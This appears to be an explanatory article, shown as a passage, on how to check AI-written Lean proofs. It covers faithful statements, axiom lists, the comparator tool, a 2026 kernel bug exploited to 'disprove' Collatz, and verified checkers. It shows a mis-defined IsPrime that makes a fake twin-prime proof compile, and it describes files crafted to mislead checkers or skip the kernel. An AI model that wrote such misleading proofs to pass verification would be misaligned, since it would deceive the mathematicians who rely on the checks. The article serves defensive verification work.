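    ∃ c ∈ Set.Ioo (0 : ℝ) 1, ∃ s : Fin 8 → EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 3),
      ∀ x ∈ K, ∃ i, ∃ y ∈ K, x = c • y + s i
```

The first three lines describe a convex body K in three-dimensional space. The last two state that, for some scale c between 0 and 1 and eight shifts s, every point x of K lies in one of the eight scaled, shifted copies of K. All the terms come from Mathlib, so a reader doesn't have to check any definitions written by the agents.

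## What a Lean check of these proofs establishes

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true. But Lean can't check whether the statement is faithful, meaning it has the same content as the theorem mathematicians intended. Unlike the statement about eight copies, some formal statements depend on long chains of definitions that few people have read.

On 12 November 2026, the day before Google's report, Xena, a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, set out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially if an AI wrote it:

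1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, using only the accepted axioms?
4. Do proof checkers accept the proof outside the author's own setup?

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees Lean code next to a paper could easily assume that it does.

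### A famous conjecture with a wrong definition

Xena's first example is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles, but no proof of it will, so anyone who tries to prove it will probably discover the mistake.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy is harder to notice, because the proof compiles too. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. Here is a complete proof of something that looks very much like it:

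```lean
import Mathlib

def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  2 ≤ p ∧ ∀ d : ℕ, 2 ≤ d → d < p → ¬ p ∣ d

theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) : ∃ p > N, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime (p + 2) := by
  have every (p : ℕ) (hp : 2 ≤ p) : IsPrime p :=
    ⟨hp, fun d hd hlt hdvd => by
      have := Nat.le_of_dvd (by omega) hdvd
      omega⟩
  exact ⟨N + 2, by omega, every _ (by omega), every _ (by omega)⟩
```

A correct definition would require that no number d from 2 to p − 1 divides p. This one swaps d and p in the divisibility condition, so it requires that p divides no such d. A number never divides a smaller positive number, so every number from 2 upwards counts as "prime", including 4 and 9. For any N, p = N + 2 then satisfies the statement.

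The proof itself contains no `sorry` and uses no unusual axioms, so it would pass the other three tests. To find the mistake, a reader has to read the definition of `IsPrime` or test it, for instance by trying to prove that 4 is not prime.

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents six misleading Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the six use altered definitions or types. These three pass every kernel and can be detected only by reading the files.

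That reading can take a lot of work. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. For Axiom's classification of the finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions matter, and Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The theorem gives a complete list of groups, so a wrong definition of one group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. A proof would not reveal the mistake in the twin prime example, because that mistake makes the statement weaker.

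Small projects have the same problem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind that website's pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

### Compiling the code and comparing the statement

Compiling long code takes a large computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB, and the code compiled. The author had also put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling Lean code can run programs hidden in it, which could in theory delete files.

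The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious, and recommends using a program called comparator to check any proof that might be malicious.

comparator works with two files. The challenge file contains the theorem's statement, preferably in terms of trusted definitions, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The solution file contains the theorem with its proof. According to Reservoir, comparator also takes a list of permitted axioms. It confirms that the two statements are the same, that the proof uses only those axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

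A Lean file can introduce its own notation, so a line that looks like 2 + 2 = 5 can stand for something true. Reading the statement in the author's own code is therefore not enough. With a separate challenge file, a person reads a statement that the author's code could not have altered.

Almost all of Mathlib needs at most three axioms. `propext` makes equivalent statements equal, `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once they are grouped together, and `Classical.choice` is a form of the axiom of choice. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. If any step of the proof uses `sorry`, even in another file, the list includes `sorryAx`. The list also includes any theorem the proof depends on that was declared as an axiom. Two of Sonny's files use tricks of this kind.

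The list can gain a standard axiom without anything being wrong, though an unfamiliar axiom would be a reason to worry. Artificial Wasteland has a one-line theorem that depends on two of the three standard axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and on all three under 4.36.0, because the newer version proves a minor fact differently.

Even then, the author's code has been running in the process that produces the compiled result, and could have interfered with it. Sonny's sixth file makes Lean skip the kernel and still builds without an error. For the fourth test, Lean therefore exports the finished proof to a plain data file, which other programs check.

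### The kernel bug of July 2026

All of this relies on the kernel rejecting bad proofs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, made with the help of AI, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The kernel accepted Kumar's file, which contained no `sorry`, even though the proof was wrong.

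de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what happened. Lean users can define nested types of data, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles a nested type by building a simpler auxiliary one. If a parameter of the type played no part in the data, it disappeared at this stage and the kernel never checked it. A nonsensical expression in that place could lead to a contradiction, and any statement at all follows from a contradiction.

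Lean's ordinary front end catches the bad expression, so the exploit needs a program that passes the definition directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of "false" and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, warns that the exploit worked even with comparator.

Kumar's file had also passed nanoda, a second checker written separately in Rust. nanoda did examine the neglected parameter, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week earlier, so an up-to-date version would have rejected the file.

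In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that the episode counts against storing whole proofs for a second checker to examine. He knew of no case of an independent checker finding an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. But two days later de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched the kernel with an AI specialized in security and found more mistakes, and that nanoda caught every one. Paulson's observation may still hold, because these were deliberate attacks rather than errors in real proofs. However, a second checker has to stop deliberate attacks.

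In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three further soundness problems, which AI had also helped to find. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to.

### con-leche, a checker with its own proof

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a checker that could be proved never to accept a false theorem. His first attempt, begun on 30 July, justified each step in set theory as it checked a proof, which took too much bookkeeping to be practical. His next checker, con-leche, does not have to do this because a single proof covers the program itself.

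*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning its types can be read as sets and its theorems as true statements about those sets. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. This also addresses the worry that Lean's logic, and not just the kernel program, might be faulty.

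The remaining assumptions are that set theory is consistent and that the official kernel correctly checked the proof about con-leche. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust as con-ron, with a proof that the translation follows the same algorithm. The same bug is very unlikely to occur in both compilers. con-leche is also fast, taking about 100 seconds to check all of Mathlib on eight threads.

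On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known exceptions at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib already contained a two-line statement of it that experts had vetted. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks made that day.

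| Test | Result for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Faithful statement | Mathlib's own definition |
| Compiling | all 175,187 files, with no errors |
| Same theorem, accepted axioms | con-leche matched the statement; three standard axioms |
| Other checkers | nanoda accepted the export in 28 minutes, con-leche in just over 3 |

The exported proof is 61.6 GB. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict on it because they didn't support one type of definition in it. A verified checker may fail to reach a verdict on a correct proof, but it must never accept an incorrect one. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four of Xena's criteria. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code.

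### Formal Papers and its "megatheorems"

Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is a collection of AI-written Lean versions of papers in mathematics and computer science. It shows original statements beside their Lean versions, lists the axioms, and links to definitions. It also has a ledger of "megatheorems", which appear to be major published results that the formalizations cite instead of proving.

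Google DeepMind says that Lean's kernel has checked the code, which contains no `sorry`, but warns that people still need to verify that the formal statements are faithful and that the cited megatheorems are stated correctly.

A misstated megatheorem can do more damage than a misstated conclusion. Suppose a paper cites Fermat's Last Theorem, and the paper's Lean version assumes the faulty statement from Xena's post. That statement is false, so it implies anything, including 1 = 2. Lean would accept the proof because the conclusion follows from the assumption. `#print axioms` would reveal the assumption if the code declared it as an axiom, but not if it was one of the theorem's hypotheses.

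Deligne's bound from the Weil conjectures is a natural candidate for such a ledger because many papers cite it. With a complete Lean proof of the bound, formal versions of those papers would no longer have to assume it.

### The tests applied to Google's results

A person has to read very little to know what the Courtade–Kumar theorem is. Here is one way to state it with Mathlib's definition of entropy:

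```lean
open Real

noncomputable def average {n : ℕ} (g : (Fin n → Bool) → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  (∑ y, g y) / 2 ^ n

noncomputable def chanceOfYes {n : ℕ} (p : ℝ) (f : (Fin n → Bool) → Bool)
    (y : Fin n → Bool) : ℝ :=
  ∑ x, if f x then ∏ i, (if x i = y i then 1 - p else p) else 0

def CourtadeKumar : Prop :=
  ∀ (n : ℕ) (p : ℝ) (f : (Fin n → Bool) → Bool), 0 ≤ p → p ≤ 1 →
    binEntropy (average (chanceOfYes p f))
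      - average (fun y => binEntropy (chanceOfYes p f y)) ≤ log 2 - binEntropy p
```

`chanceOfYes` is the probability that f(X) is "yes" when the received string is y, and `average` takes the mean over all 2ⁿ strings. The left side of the inequality is the information f(X) gives about Y.

These ten lines are easy to get wrong because Mathlib's `binEntropy` uses natural logarithms, so one bit is `log 2` rather than 1. With 1 on the right, the limit at p = 0.1 would be 0.974 bits instead of 0.531. The old upper bound of (1 − 2p)² gives 0.64 bits there, and it is below the mistaken limit at every noise level. Lean would accept a proof of the mistaken statement, but the result would have been known long before 2026.

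Google's version may be worded differently from the ten lines above, but anyone can compare the two. Chen and colleagues have published their Lean code with instructions for repeating the check. A reader could put the ten lines into a challenge file and write a short proof that Google's theorem implies them, which comparator would then check.

The axioms are especially important to check here because the proof contains so many numerical certificates. Lean's `native_decide` shortcut runs a calculation as an ordinary compiled program and accepts the answer, which adds an axiom to the list. Chen and colleagues probably avoided it, since it would have made most of the 50 million lines of code unnecessary.

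The main difficulty in the fourth test is size. In October, de Moura mentioned the Courtade–Kumar code among the projects that make scalability a major concern. To check the Riemann proof, con-leche needed about 50 GB of memory. If memory and time grow in proportion to the number of lines, the Courtade–Kumar code would take about 150 GB and ten minutes on the same machine. It could take longer because it relies heavily on calculation, and heavy calculations made another checker, lean4lean, exceed its default limit on five files of the Riemann proof.

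Lean has also accepted two of the other proofs of the conjecture, so confidence in it doesn't depend on this code alone. The long code matters more for Chen and colleagues' general inequality, which the other papers don't prove.

The table compares how much a person and the machine have to read. The figures in the last column are estimates, except for the five lines for eight smaller copies.

| Result | Lean code | What a person has to read |
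|---|---|---|
| Courtade–Kumar | 50 million lines | about 10 lines |
| Weil conjectures, as a theorem about counting points | 1.8 million lines | about a page |
| Weil conjectures, including the Betti numbers | 1.8 million lines | possibly thousands of lines |
| Knuth's cycles | length not reported | about 5 lines, plus the rules for the cycles |
| Eight smaller copies | 13,725 lines | 5 lines |

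The estimate with the Betti numbers is so much higher because the statement has to include any definitions missing from Mathlib, as the statement of the Hodge conjecture does.

Outsiders can't yet run any of the four tests on the Weil conjectures formalization, because they have no link to the code. But someone could write the challenge file now, and a number theorist could agree to its wording before seeing Google's version. The theorem is already known to be true, so the tests would establish how much of it the agents formalized.

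Knuth's problem shows that a formal statement can be true and still leave out the new part of a result. One can state in a few lines that three suitable cycles exist for every m greater than 2, but that had been known since March. The agents' new result is that certain simple rules produce the cycles, so a faithful formal statement of it has to include those rules.

### What a reader can learn from a very long proof

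The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was available only as source code, with a four-page announcement (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed within a day that it was correct, and wrote that they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. Mathematicians can use the theorem, and every result that assumed it becomes unconditional, but most mathematicians won't know why it is true until such work appears.

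Mathematicians can use a Lean proof to answer specific questions even if nobody reads it from beginning to end. Lean can display the statement of any lemma and trace which other results depend on it. A mathematician who wonders whether an assumption is necessary can delete it and see which steps fail. If none do, the theorem is more general than stated. A failed step doesn't prove that the assumption is necessary, because another proof might not need it.

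How much this helps depends on the code. If its main lemmas have clear statements, a few hundred of them could serve as an outline. But agents have little reason to write such lemmas if their only goal is to pass the check. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization accepts any solution that passes comparator, and its organizers say they don't try to measure whether the code is readable or reusable. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but worry about calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

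Besides the code and the paper, Chen and colleagues wrote a short note explaining how to reduce the conjecture to an inequality in a few variables and where the main lower bounds come from. Readers of the note can understand why the number of bits drops out, though the boxes at the end involve little to understand beyond the fact that the numbers work out.

A shorter proof can provide what a Lean check does not. The bound Q in *On the most informative Boolean function under noise* is an older general bound minus a simple correction, so a reader can see what the older bound left out. For the AND of two bits at p = 0.1, the correction lowers the bound from 0.519 bits to 0.437.

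People can also learn ideas from a very long proof by reading a few pages of explanation. The footnote that led to the six-page argument for Deligne's bound was in Alpöge's notes on the Riemann proof, and nobody had to read 17 million lines of Lean to use it.
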